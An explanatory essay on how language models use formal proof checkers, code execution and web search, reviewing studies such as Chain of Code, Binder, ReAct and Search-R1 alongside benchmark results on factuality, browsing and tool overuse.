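Lean's `native_decide` command can also settle a finite calculation by running code. The result then depends on the software that compiles and runs the code as well as on the kernel. Vals AI first rejected proofs that used this command but now accepts them, because its instructions had not prohibited them.

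Formal proofs can be far too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, after working on it with Claude. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released the proof as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Checking proofs this long also takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, but the check succeeded on one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

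### Whether Lean checked the right statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The faulty version is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A model could disprove it in one line, and Lean would accept that proof, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

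Writing a formal statement of a theorem is a translation step, like the one for word problems. For ProofBench, specialists wrote the formal statements and others reviewed them. The difficulty of the translation depends on the subject. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a major recent result on the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library. By contrast, Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. An error in any of these definitions could change what the statement means.

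In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions a dispute over whether the formal statement in Lean matches the result described in words.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues count 78 problems, or 21%, that the manuscripts settled with a counterexample. They do not say how many of the counterexamples came from running code. Most of the other results are general proofs.

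About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn had Lean code, which fits the idea that formal checking catches such errors. But the evidence is weak, because three manuscripts chosen at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time.

A manuscript can also come with Lean code that does not check its main result. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the main theorem, and that OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For example, the Lean code for a manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, proves only a corollary from the paper.

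For many of the others, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with those in the manuscripts by mid-November. Xena gives no reason to expect differences, but the comparison still requires someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics. According to Xena, such a person could easily check most of the statements.

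## Questions that depend on judgement

A proof assistant accepts only formal statements, and Python runs only exact instructions. Many ordinary questions cannot be fully expressed in either form, because part of the answer depends on judgement. For example, nobody knows how to write a Python function that reliably detects sarcasm. Researchers have therefore built hybrids in which a program calls a language model for such judgements and computes the rest exactly.

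### What a program needs

A program can answer a question on its own under three conditions:

1. The question gives the facts that the answer depends on, or the model can name them.
2. Exact rules connect those facts to the answer.
3. The rules lead to one answer, with nothing left to decide.

The problem about Olivia's bagels meets all three, since it states every quantity and needs only a multiplication and a subtraction.

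"Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is harder to turn into a program. It comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) contrasts it with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which spells out what to compare. The model has to work out that dates matter and then supply them, since the question contains none. After that, a program has little to do:

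```python
aristotle_died = -322
first_laptop = 1981
print("yes" if aristotle_died >= first_laptop else "no")
```

The rule in this program is also reliable only when the program prints "no", as it does for Aristotle. Someone who died before laptops existed cannot have used one, but the program would print "yes" for everyone who died after 1981, including people who never used a computer.

Other questions mix judgement with calculation. One in *Chain of Code* lists an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and asks for the number of fruits. The expected answer is 7, but a botanist would also count the pepper and answer 8. Python can do the addition, but it can't determine whether the pepper should count as a fruit.

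The vegetable-counting questions that Gao and colleagues used to test PAL are of this mixed kind. Codex got 37.6% of them right when it answered immediately and 96.7% with PAL, so it must have listed the right items and quantities in almost every program. But the vegetables in this test were easy to identify. If the items were harder to classify, Codex could list the wrong ones, and the program would still run and return a wrong total.

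### Programs for commonsense questions

Chen and colleagues conjectured that program of thoughts (PoT) is "not the best option" for commonsense questions such as those in StrategyQA, but did not test this. Later work mostly supports the conjecture.

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each question into a chain of symbolic steps, which a conventional solver then carried out. They report that this beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten tests, covering mathematics, planning, family relations and questions that combine several facts. The exception is apparently StrategyQA. In a summary on the DebugML website, the researchers describe a large gap between their method and others on this test. They think the main cause is that Codex had seen little Datalog, the language for facts and logical rules that it had to write.

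Programs in Python have also done badly on StrategyQA, so unfamiliarity with Datalog can't be the whole explanation. *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods using two OpenAI models. Except in the first row, the prompts contained two solved examples from unrelated tasks.

| Method | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) |
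|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, with StrategyQA examples | 81.7 | 71.6 |
| Chain of thought | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| PoT | 68.6 | 50.2 |
| Natural language embedded program | 81.2 | 61.1 |

PoT scored 10 points below chain of thought with GPT-4 and 18 points below it with GPT-3.5. The scoring method may have exaggerated these gaps. Any output without an explicit "yes" counted as "no", so a program that correctly printed `True` would have been marked wrong.

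A natural language embedded program is also ordinary Python, but it has a fixed layout. The model writes the relevant knowledge in a labelled table, defines a function that works on the table, then prints the answer as a sentence. One StrategyQA question is "Lil Wayne similar real name rapper has over quadruple Wayne's Grammy awards?" GPT-4 stored two entries: Lil Wayne, born Dwayne Michael Carter Jr., with 5 awards, and Jay-Z, born Shawn Corey Carter, with 23. The function checked whether 23 is more than 4 × 5 and correctly returned "yes".

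With chain of thought, the model compared Lil Wayne with Lil Twist, who had no Grammys, and answered "no". It had picked the wrong rapper, an error unrelated to arithmetic. The program's answer also depended almost entirely on what the model remembered. If the model had credited Lil Wayne with six awards, the function would have compared 23 with 24 and returned "no".

PoT and embedded programs both run in Python, so the embedded programs' 12.6-point lead with GPT-4 must come from how the model wrote them, not from exact execution. The embedded layout probably helps by making the model recall and label the facts before it starts to reason. With GPT-3.5, the layout also helped, by about 11 points over PoT, but the embedded programs scored 7 points below chain of thought.

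On six mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-4 averaged 57.2% with chain of thought, 83.9% with PoT and 91.6% with embedded programs. Part of the 7.7-point gap between the last two comes from repeated attempts. On two of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues let the model write up to three more programs if the first one crashed, which helped embedded programs more than PoT. Without the extra attempts, the gap shrinks to about 4.5 points.

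The fixed layout does not prevent misreadings. Another of Zhang and colleagues' programs looks for US presidents elected after 1950 and born on a Monday. The model replaced "elected" with "took office", which has a convenient date, so the program stores that date for each president and prints Gerald Ford, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton. Zhang and colleagues present this as correct, but Ford took over when Richard Nixon resigned and never won a presidential election.

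Zhang and colleagues also tried programs on tasks that depend almost entirely on judgement, such as naming the emotion in a short text. GPT-4 wrote a tree of yes-or-no questions once for the whole task, and a small language model answered them for each text. This method classified 54.5% of the texts correctly, compared with 49.2% when the small model chose among the six emotions without a tree. A program that used no language model scored 40.6%.

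On a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, a program without a model scored 69.1%, apparently doing as well as the trees. A program that approved every sentence would get the same score, because 721 of the 1,043 sentences in the test's validation set are acceptable.

### Asking a model from inside a query

*Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents Binder, a method for answering questions about tables. A language model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and inserts calls to a language model where SQL has no suitable rule.

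One question asks for the best-selling shirt made in North America and with no chemicals. The table lists countries but not continents, and it describes the shirts in words. In simplified form, the query is:

```sql
SELECT shirt FROM t
WHERE f("North America?"; made_in) = 'yes'
  AND f("No chemicals?"; shirt) = 'yes'
ORDER BY sales DESC LIMIT 1
```

Each call to `f` sends a column of the table to Codex, which returns a new column of yes-or-no answers. SQL then keeps the rows where both answers are yes and picks the one with the highest sales. Whether Mexico is in North America has a definite answer, but "no chemicals" is vaguer, and Cheng and colleagues take it to mean pure cotton.

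No column seems useful for answering "which shirt is the most suitable for a formal event?", so the SQL query passes the question to Codex, which names a shirt. SQL adds nothing in this case. Cheng and colleagues point out that passing the whole question and table to the model is the same as asking it directly.

Binder was tested on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. Plain SQL cannot express about a fifth of them, either because they need outside knowledge or because SQL lacks the necessary operation.

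| Method, all with Codex | SQL can express the question (%) | SQL cannot (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 53.4 | 40.3 | 50.5 |
| Plain SQL | 68.4 | 31.2 | 60.2 |
| Binder | 71.8 | 41.3 | 65.0 |

On questions that SQL can express, plain SQL queries scored 15 points higher than direct answers. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from writing the query and how much from running it. On questions that SQL cannot express, Binder, which puts model calls inside a query, scored only one point higher than asking Codex directly. The model calls made up for what SQL lacks, but the query around them added almost nothing.

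Plain SQL got 31.2% of the inexpressible questions right, partly by luck. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these questions that both SQL and Binder had answered correctly, and found that 33 of the SQL programs had reached the answer by luck, compared with 12 of Binder's. When Binder used Python instead of SQL, it scored 34.4% on the inexpressible questions, six points below direct answers. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Codex was less familiar with querying tables in Python.

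Of 100 Binder answers marked wrong, 64 came from programs that did not express what the question meant, and half of those programs lacked a call to the language model that they needed. In only 15 cases, the program was right but the model answered a call incorrectly. Deciding which parts of a question needed judgement therefore caused more errors than the judgements themselves. Another 16 answers were actually right or had been marked against a faulty official answer.

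### Simulating the lines Python cannot run

Chain of Code lets a model write functions that don't exist. For the question about fruits, the program loops over the objects and calls `is_fruit(object)`, which nobody has defined. It runs one line at a time:

1. Python stores the objects and their quantities.
2. Python reaches `is_fruit("orange")` and raises an error.
3. Software catches the error and gives the model the question, the earlier lines and the stored values. The model writes the result, True.
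4. Python adds the one orange to the total and moves on to the violin.

The final total is 7. In the sarcasm example, the model would likewise supply the value of `is_sarcastic` for each sentence, and Python would count the results.

*Chain of Code* tests the method on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because they were difficult for language models. The tests used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with three solved examples of each task in the prompt. To separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it, one version had the model simulate every line, and another used only Python and counted any program that failed to run as wrong.

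| Task | Answer only (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Model simulates all code (%) | Python only (%) | Chain of Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 41 | 71 | 58 | 80 | 95 |
| 12 language tasks | 67 | 74 | 68 | 18 | 74 |
| All 23 tasks | 55 | 72 | 63 | 48 | 84 |
| Order of adjectives | 63 | 64 | 62 | 0 | 98 |
| Sarcasm | 70 | 71 | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| Humorous names | 76 | 70 | 56 | 0 | 55 |

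Chain of Code beat chain of thought by 12 points overall, and exact execution accounts for all of that gain. When the model had to simulate the code, it scored 9 points below chain of thought. The structure of code helped compared with answering immediately, but ordinary written reasoning helped more. On the algorithmic tasks, having Python run the lines it could raised accuracy from 58% to 95%.

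The language tasks show no average gain, and even the tie with chain of thought depends on one task. In that task, the model has to say which of two phrases has its adjectives in the usual English order, such as "small grey square cloth Japanese shoe" or "small square grey Japanese cloth shoe". The program contains a ranking in which size is 2, shape 4, colour 5, origin 6 and material 7. The model labels each adjective, and Python looks up the ranks:

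- The first phrase gives 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, which rises twice.
- The second phrase gives 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, which rises four times, so it is the answer.

This task is close to ideal for a hybrid of language model and code. Labelling "cloth" as a material takes knowledge of English, while code can do the ranking and comparison exactly. On the other language tasks, Chain of Code averages 71% and chain of thought 75%.

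The 98% also depends heavily on the examples, whose writers had already done the hard part of the translation step. The same program solves every question in this task, so the model could copy it, including the ranking, and change only the phrases. When the examples came from other tasks, Chain of Code scored 61% across the collection and chain of thought scored 55%. With a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code, both methods scored 47%.

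Writing code lowered accuracy most on the humorous-names task, where the model chooses the funniest small change to the name of a film or band. The model scored 76% when it answered directly, 70% after reasoning in text (chain of thought) and 55% with Chain of Code. A joke has no obvious sub-steps, so the model has to invent some to write a program. On the sarcasm task, Chain of Code scored five points higher than chain of thought, but the task has fewer than 200 questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

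### Where written reasoning helps at all

Chain of thought scored within about a point of answering immediately on sarcasm, humorous names and the order of adjectives. Sprague, Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). They combined results from more than 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped a great deal with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

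Results from Sprague and colleagues suggest that written reasoning (chain of thought) and code both help mostly with carrying out exact steps. They also found that a symbolic solver did this work better than chain of thought. Questions of taste or tone involve few such steps, so neither method can help much with them.

These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, and the advantage of hybrids was already shrinking. With GPT-4 and the same kind of examples, Chain of Code scored 91% on BIG-Bench Hard and chain of thought 88%. In a more natural test, GPT-4 was given no examples and told to write Python if that would help. As with the older model, code helped only when Python ran it. GPT-4 scored 82% that way, 78% with chain of thought and 75% when it had to simulate the code.

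Recent tests of reasoning models mostly leave out questions of judgement. For example, the 40 tasks that Tong and colleagues used in 2026 all have answers that software can check, so the large gains from running code on them do not carry over to sarcasm or humour. Systems that combine a model with a solver still have to allow for questions that do not meet the solver's conditions. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates a problem into logical facts and a query, and a solver works out what follows. If the translation is faulty or the question has no unique answer, the system relaxes the logic so that it can still answer, but that answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from the stated facts.

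A current model that alternates between text and code can handle a question that mixes judgement and calculation without special software. For example, it can decide in text which items are fruits, then write a program that adds them up. Calling a model from inside a program remains useful when the same judgement must be made for thousands of items. Cheng and colleagues enlarged tables to as many as 500 rows, more than Codex could read at once. Direct answers became far less accurate, while Binder, which needed only three rows to write its query, lost very little accuracy.

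## Questions whose facts must be looked up

A program can't answer a question without the necessary facts, even if the question has one right answer and an exact rule for reaching it. This is the usual situation in open-domain question answering, the task of answering factual questions on any subject without being given a text that contains the answer. A code interpreter transforms the information in a program but adds no facts about the world. In FinQA, the model could take its figures from the financial report it received, but for an open-domain question it has to recall the facts or search for them.

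### An exact answer from a wrong year

Suppose someone asks how many years passed between the publication of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and *The Descent of Man*. The program is one subtraction:

```python
origin = 1859
descent = 1871
print(descent - origin)
```

Python prints 12, which is correct. If the model wrongly gives the first year as 1857, Python prints 14 with no error message. A current model hardly needs Python for this subtraction. The error can come from the two years, which the model writes into the program before Python runs it.

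A right answer does not prove that the facts were right either. With 1860 and 1872, the program would also print 12.

Hu and colleagues point out that a language model's training data limits what it knows. If a program lacks a fact it needs, having the model rewrite it does not help, because the model relies on the same knowledge to write the new version.

### One fact, linked facts, and facts with a calculation

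Some questions require a single fact, such as this one from Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025): "Who played harmonica on 'The Rockford Files' theme song?" A program could only print a name that the model had already supplied. Even when the answer is a number, there is usually nothing to calculate. In the 1,000 short factual questions of Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, 22% of the answers are dates and 19% are other numbers, but these are recorded facts that the model has to recall.

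Other questions link several facts, and one answer determines what to look up next. To find where the writer of *On the Origin of Species* was born, the solver must first find the name, Darwin, and then his birthplace, Shrewsbury. Code can pass the name from one step to the next, but it cannot supply either fact.

Code is more useful when a question combines facts with a calculation. Another question from Google DeepMind requires adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers: a Briton who beat Vazik Kazarian in 1960, a Moroccan who fought in that year's light welterweight event, and a Dane who boxed in both 1960 and 1964. The model has to identify each man and find his birth year before Python can add them. If it has an independent 90% chance of getting each year right, it gets all three right 73% of the time (0.9³), and exact addition cannot raise that figure.

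Lin and Xu informally extend their random-oracle argument to search engines, since a model without search has to guess what a search would have found. For example, if each of three boxers could have been born in any of 16 years, a random guess at all three birth years would be right once in 4,096 attempts (16³) on average.

The argument applies only to facts that the model has not learned. The publication year of *On the Origin of Species* appears in many texts, so a model can usually recall it without looking it up.

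### How retrieval works

Retrieval means fetching documents, by search engine or index, for the model to read before it answers. It has four steps:

1. **Query.** The model or other software turns the question into a search query.
2. **Documents.** A search engine or index returns the passages that match best.
3. **Reading.** Software puts these passages into the model's text, and the model picks out the facts it needs.
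4. **Answer.** The model replies, with a calculation if the question requires one.

The model could search for the titles of the two books and copy 1859 and 1871 from the results into its program. The task then resembles a FinQA question, where the main risk is copying the wrong figure.

In the simplest method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches once, usually with the question as the query. This works poorly when one fact is needed to look up the next, because the query cannot contain a name the model has yet to find. Toolformer had a similar limit, since it could make only one tool call per question.

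### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between reasoning in text and using Wikipedia. It could take three actions:

- **Search** for a name, which returned the first five sentences of that Wikipedia page, or five similar names if the page did not exist.
- **Look up** a word or phrase, which returned the next sentence on the page that contained it.
- **Finish** with an answer.

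Google's PaLM 540B was given a few solved examples and tested on two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. For each claim in FEVER, the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or does not settle it.

| Method | HotpotQA (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
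| Wikipedia actions without written reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then a vote if ReAct finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| A vote, then ReAct if no answer gets half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat chain of thought on FEVER but scored two points lower on HotpotQA. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA solutions from each method. Chain of thought invented facts or reasoning in 56% of its failures, and ReAct in none. But ReAct made more reasoning errors (47% of its failures, compared with 16%), and it sometimes repeated the same steps without making progress. In another 23% of its failures, the search returned nothing useful.

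The search tool was deliberately weak, so a better one would probably have reduced that last figure. The two combined methods did best, which suggests that memory and search often failed on different questions.

Smaller models could not learn the ReAct format well from examples in a prompt. But after Yao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on 3,000 successful ReAct solutions, it outperformed a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model using any of the prompting methods they tried.

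### Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to search, without recorded solutions to imitate. The loop is the same as for running code, except that the model writes a search query and software inserts the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The reward depends only on the final answer:

reward = 1 if the answer matches the known one exactly, and 0 otherwise.

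Jin and colleagues masked the retrieved passages during training, as other researchers did with interpreter output. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 43.1% with masking and 34.3% without it.

The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B by type of question. Three of the sets consist mostly of questions about single facts, and four require linked facts.

| Method | Single facts (%) | Linked facts (%) | All seven sets (%) |
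|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 22.7 | 14.6 | 18.1 |
| RAG | 44.2 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 34.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 52.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches once, nearly doubled accuracy on questions that need a single fact but added only about 5 points on questions that need several linked facts. Search-R1, which can search repeatedly, beat RAG by 8 points on single-fact questions and by 16 points on linked ones, as one would expect if the second search often depends on the result of the first. The model also learned to search more often during training.

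Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 improves on RAG by 41% overall, a relative gain that corresponds to 12.7 points. Some of this gain comes from training, because the RAG model had no extra training on such questions. A fairer comparison is with the model that had the same kind of training but no search, which scored 15.5 points lower than Search-R1.

The 43.1% is also the best of four results with 7-billion-parameter models. The other three, which used a different training algorithm or starting model, ranged from 35.0% to 39.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the best result in the main comparison was 32.5%, about 5 points above RAG.

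### Short questions from memory

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests how accurately models answer short factual questions without search. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), it has 4,326 questions, and both GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50% when it came out. Some of its official answers were wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents a corrected selection of 1,000 questions.

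Google DeepMind reports that accuracy on this newer set rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. The original selection favoured questions that were difficult for GPT-4, so the score doesn't show how often Gemini 3 Pro gets everyday questions wrong.

Scores on this test also depend on whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it is unsure. When Epoch AI asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Haiku could therefore score at most 18%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began instructing models to make a best guess and withdrew its earlier scores. Among the models it retested, the average share of unanswered questions fell from 15% to below 1%.

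Google DeepMind's suite has one test of memory and another of search, in which every model uses the same search tool. A third test supplies a document and checks whether the answer is faithful to it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these results:

| Model | From memory (%) | With web search (%) | From a supplied document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
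| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

The three tests use different questions, so the difference between the first two columns does not measure the effect of search. Google DeepMind designed the search questions to be hard even with web access, and many require several facts in sequence. But the highest and lowest scores are only 11 points apart when the models can search, compared with 46 when they answer from memory. Some of the 46-point gap may come from refusals, if Claude Opus 4.5 declines to answer as often as the smaller Claude models did in Epoch AI's tests.

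### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, another OpenAI test, has 1,266 questions that require finding information on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote them so that the answers would be hard to find but short and easy to verify. The test's designers confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could answer them.

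The best models now answer about nine in ten of the test's questions correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. With 1,266 questions, each score has a margin of error of at least about 1.6 points, so the top three scores are too close to rank those models reliably.

Open models score almost as high. Steel.dev, which tracks published BrowseComp results, lists 91.2% for Kimi K3 and 84.0% for AREX-2, a system built on a model with only 27 billion parameters.

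These scores depend heavily on the setup. Steel.dev lists scores of 69.0% and 78.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from runs that differed only in how software managed the model's earlier text when it grew too long. Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens, along with search, page fetching and code.

Results can also depend on the search engine and the number of searches. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, tested four models with four search providers and several limits on searching. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 turns.

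As with Humanity's Last Exam, most of the published scores do not separate the contribution of search from that of code.

### Programs that call a search engine

The strongest objection to the claim that programs cannot supply facts is that a program can call a search function. For Darwin's books, it could look like this:

```python
titles = ["On the Origin of Species", "The Descent of Man"]
years = []
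for title in titles:
    pages = search(title + " first published")
    years.append(find_year(pages))
print(years[1] - years[0])
```

Here the model does not need to recall either year. Current systems work this way. *BrowseMaster* (2025) presents a pair of agents, one that plans and one that searches the web through programs. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of its search tool run from inside code by default. In its instructions for reproducing its published search scores, the model also calls search from a program.

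A program can run the same search for each of 500 books, discard irrelevant text, remove duplicates and sort the results. Without the program, the model would have to write 500 queries and read every intermediate result in full.

Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) measured how much it helps a model to write code to filter search results before reading them, compared with reading them directly. The models had no other tools. Besides BrowseComp, the test included DeepsearchQA, whose questions have many correct answers.

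| Test | Model | Search only | Search with code to filter results | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, accuracy (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 46.6 | 13.3 |
| BrowseComp, accuracy (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 61.6 | 16.3 |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6 | 59.4 | 6.8 |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8 | 77.3 | 7.5 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of all correct answers that it found:

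F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has ten correct answers and the model gives eight answers, six of them correct, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is about 67%.

Filtering also reduced the tokens the models had to read by 24% on average, but it did not always save money, because the models had to write the filtering code. Weighted by price, token use fell for Sonnet 4.6 but rose for Opus 4.6.

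These gains show that code can help a lot with open-domain questions once the model has a source of facts. Web pages contain a lot of irrelevant text, which Anthropic says often makes the answer worse, and a program can remove it before the model reads the rest. But both versions of the test had web search, and without it the code would have had no pages to filter.

The answer also depends on reading the pages correctly. In the example about Darwin's books, `find_year` has to pick out the publication year. If it takes the first four-digit number in the results, and a page on *On the Origin of Species* begins with Darwin's dates, 1809–1882, the program stores 1809 and prints 62. A language model reading the page would probably avoid this mistake, but the answer would then depend on that model's reading.

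### What can still go wrong

A search may find nothing relevant, as in almost a quarter of the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues read. The query may be poor, or the collection may not contain the answer. Search-R1's copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018, so it has nothing on later events. A filter can also remove the right passage. For example, one that keeps only sentences containing "published" discards a sentence stating that *On the Origin of Species* "appeared in 1859". A program that loops over hundreds of searches may therefore omit some entries from its total without warning.

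Sources can also disagree, or seem to. The first edition of *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859 and the sixth in 1872. A program that takes its year from a page about the sixth edition will calculate that *The Descent of Man* came out a year before *Origin*. This error is easy to notice because the result is negative, but most mix-ups of this kind give a plausible number. Choosing the most common value among several pages helps only if the pages are independent, and many websites copy from one another. Facts also change. Yao and colleagues found HotpotQA questions whose official answers seemed to be out of date, so a model that finds current information can be marked wrong.

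Even with the right document, a model can misread it or add something that the document does not support. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests this separately from search by supplying the document. The three models in the table above scored only 62% to 70%. One unsupported statement can make a whole answer lose its mark, so these scores do not mean that the models misread a third of all facts.

Finally, software usually has no way to check the answer. It can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back, but it cannot detect from the years 1857 and 1871 alone that one of them is wrong. Search-R1's reward worked because the training questions came with known answers, but a user's question does not come with one. Even when the answer is known, requiring an exact match can reject correct responses. In 29% of the failed ReAct solutions that Yao and colleagues read, the answer was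 right but did not match the official wording.

Some questions allow a partial check. If a question describes a person by five details, the model can look up whether its candidate fits each one, although this relies on reading more documents. Checking is harder when the answer is a list, as in DeepsearchQA, because confirming every name the model has found does not show whether any are missing.

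## Deciding when to use a tool

Running code helps with long calculations and searching helps with missing facts, but many questions need neither. Most systems let the model decide whether to use a tool. Studies from 2026 found that models often call tools for questions they can answer without them, and sometimes fail to call tools they need.

### The cost and benefit of a call

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the choice as a comparison. A model should call a tool if

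P(correct with tool) − P(correct without) > (λ / R) × (cost with tool − cost without)

R is the value of a correct answer. The costs include tokens and delay, and λ sets how much they matter. Using a tool also adds risks, such as a badly written program, which lower the probability of a correct answer with the tool.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 units and a tool call costs 2 units more than answering in text. The call is then worth making only if it raises accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. All the numbers here are invented.

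| Question | Correct in text (%) | Correct with Python (%) | Net value of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 7 | 99.9 | 99.5 | −0.4 − 2 = −2.4 |
| Product of two 12-digit numbers | 30 | 98 | 68 − 2 = 66 |

A tool call can also be worthwhile when it doesn't improve accuracy, if it uses fewer tokens. When Kreitner and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, it used almost 9,000 tokens per multiplication, while a line of Python takes a few dozen.

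Counting tokens can understate what a call costs, as Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Accuracy*. While a model writes, the computer keeps intermediate results for all the text so far. During a tool call, it may clear them to make room for other users, and then has to process the whole text again. Long tool outputs also slow down everything the model writes afterwards. Su and colleagues measure the total in units of one input token:

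cost = sum over all turns of (text length + γ × text length × tokens written)

The factor γ depends on the model and the hardware, and is 0.002 for Qwen3-32B on the reference chip. If the text is 10,000 tokens long when the tool returns and the model writes 200 more, that turn counts as 10,000 + 0.002 × 10,000 × 200 = 14,000 units. Without the interruption, the same 200 tokens would have counted as 4,000. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2, this measure had a correlation of 0.93 with the time the model took, compared with 0.63 for a simple token count. The times exclude how long the tools took to run.

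### Unnecessary calls

Zeng and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8K question eight times without tools. They classed a question as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly at least four times, and as hard otherwise. Then they gave each model Python and let it decide when to use the tool.

| Model | Easy, text only (%) | Easy, Python available (%) | Hard, text only (%) | Hard, Python available (%) |
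|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 11.9 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 | 94.2 | 9.0 | 20.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 23.4 | 68.5 |
| Average of six leading models | 93.2 | 86.4 | 16.4 | 46.0 |

Python helped on hard questions and lowered average accuracy on easy ones, but the six models made almost as many calls on easy questions (0.53 on average) as on hard ones (0.58).

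The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The same text-only answers were apparently used to sort the questions by difficulty and to measure text-only accuracy, which would exaggerate the loss on easy questions and the gain on hard ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored only 71% on questions classed as easy, although Kutakh found that it scored 97.9% on GSM8K problems. The prompts or the marking may therefore explain some of the differences.

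In a separate test, every available tool was irrelevant to the question, so the right choice was to call none. The leading models did this 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%.

Zeng and colleagues give two explanations for overuse. One is that models misjudge what they can do without tools. The researchers estimated each model's ability from 1,024 text-only answers per question and compared it with the number of tool calls the model made. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made none on questions it nearly always got wrong.

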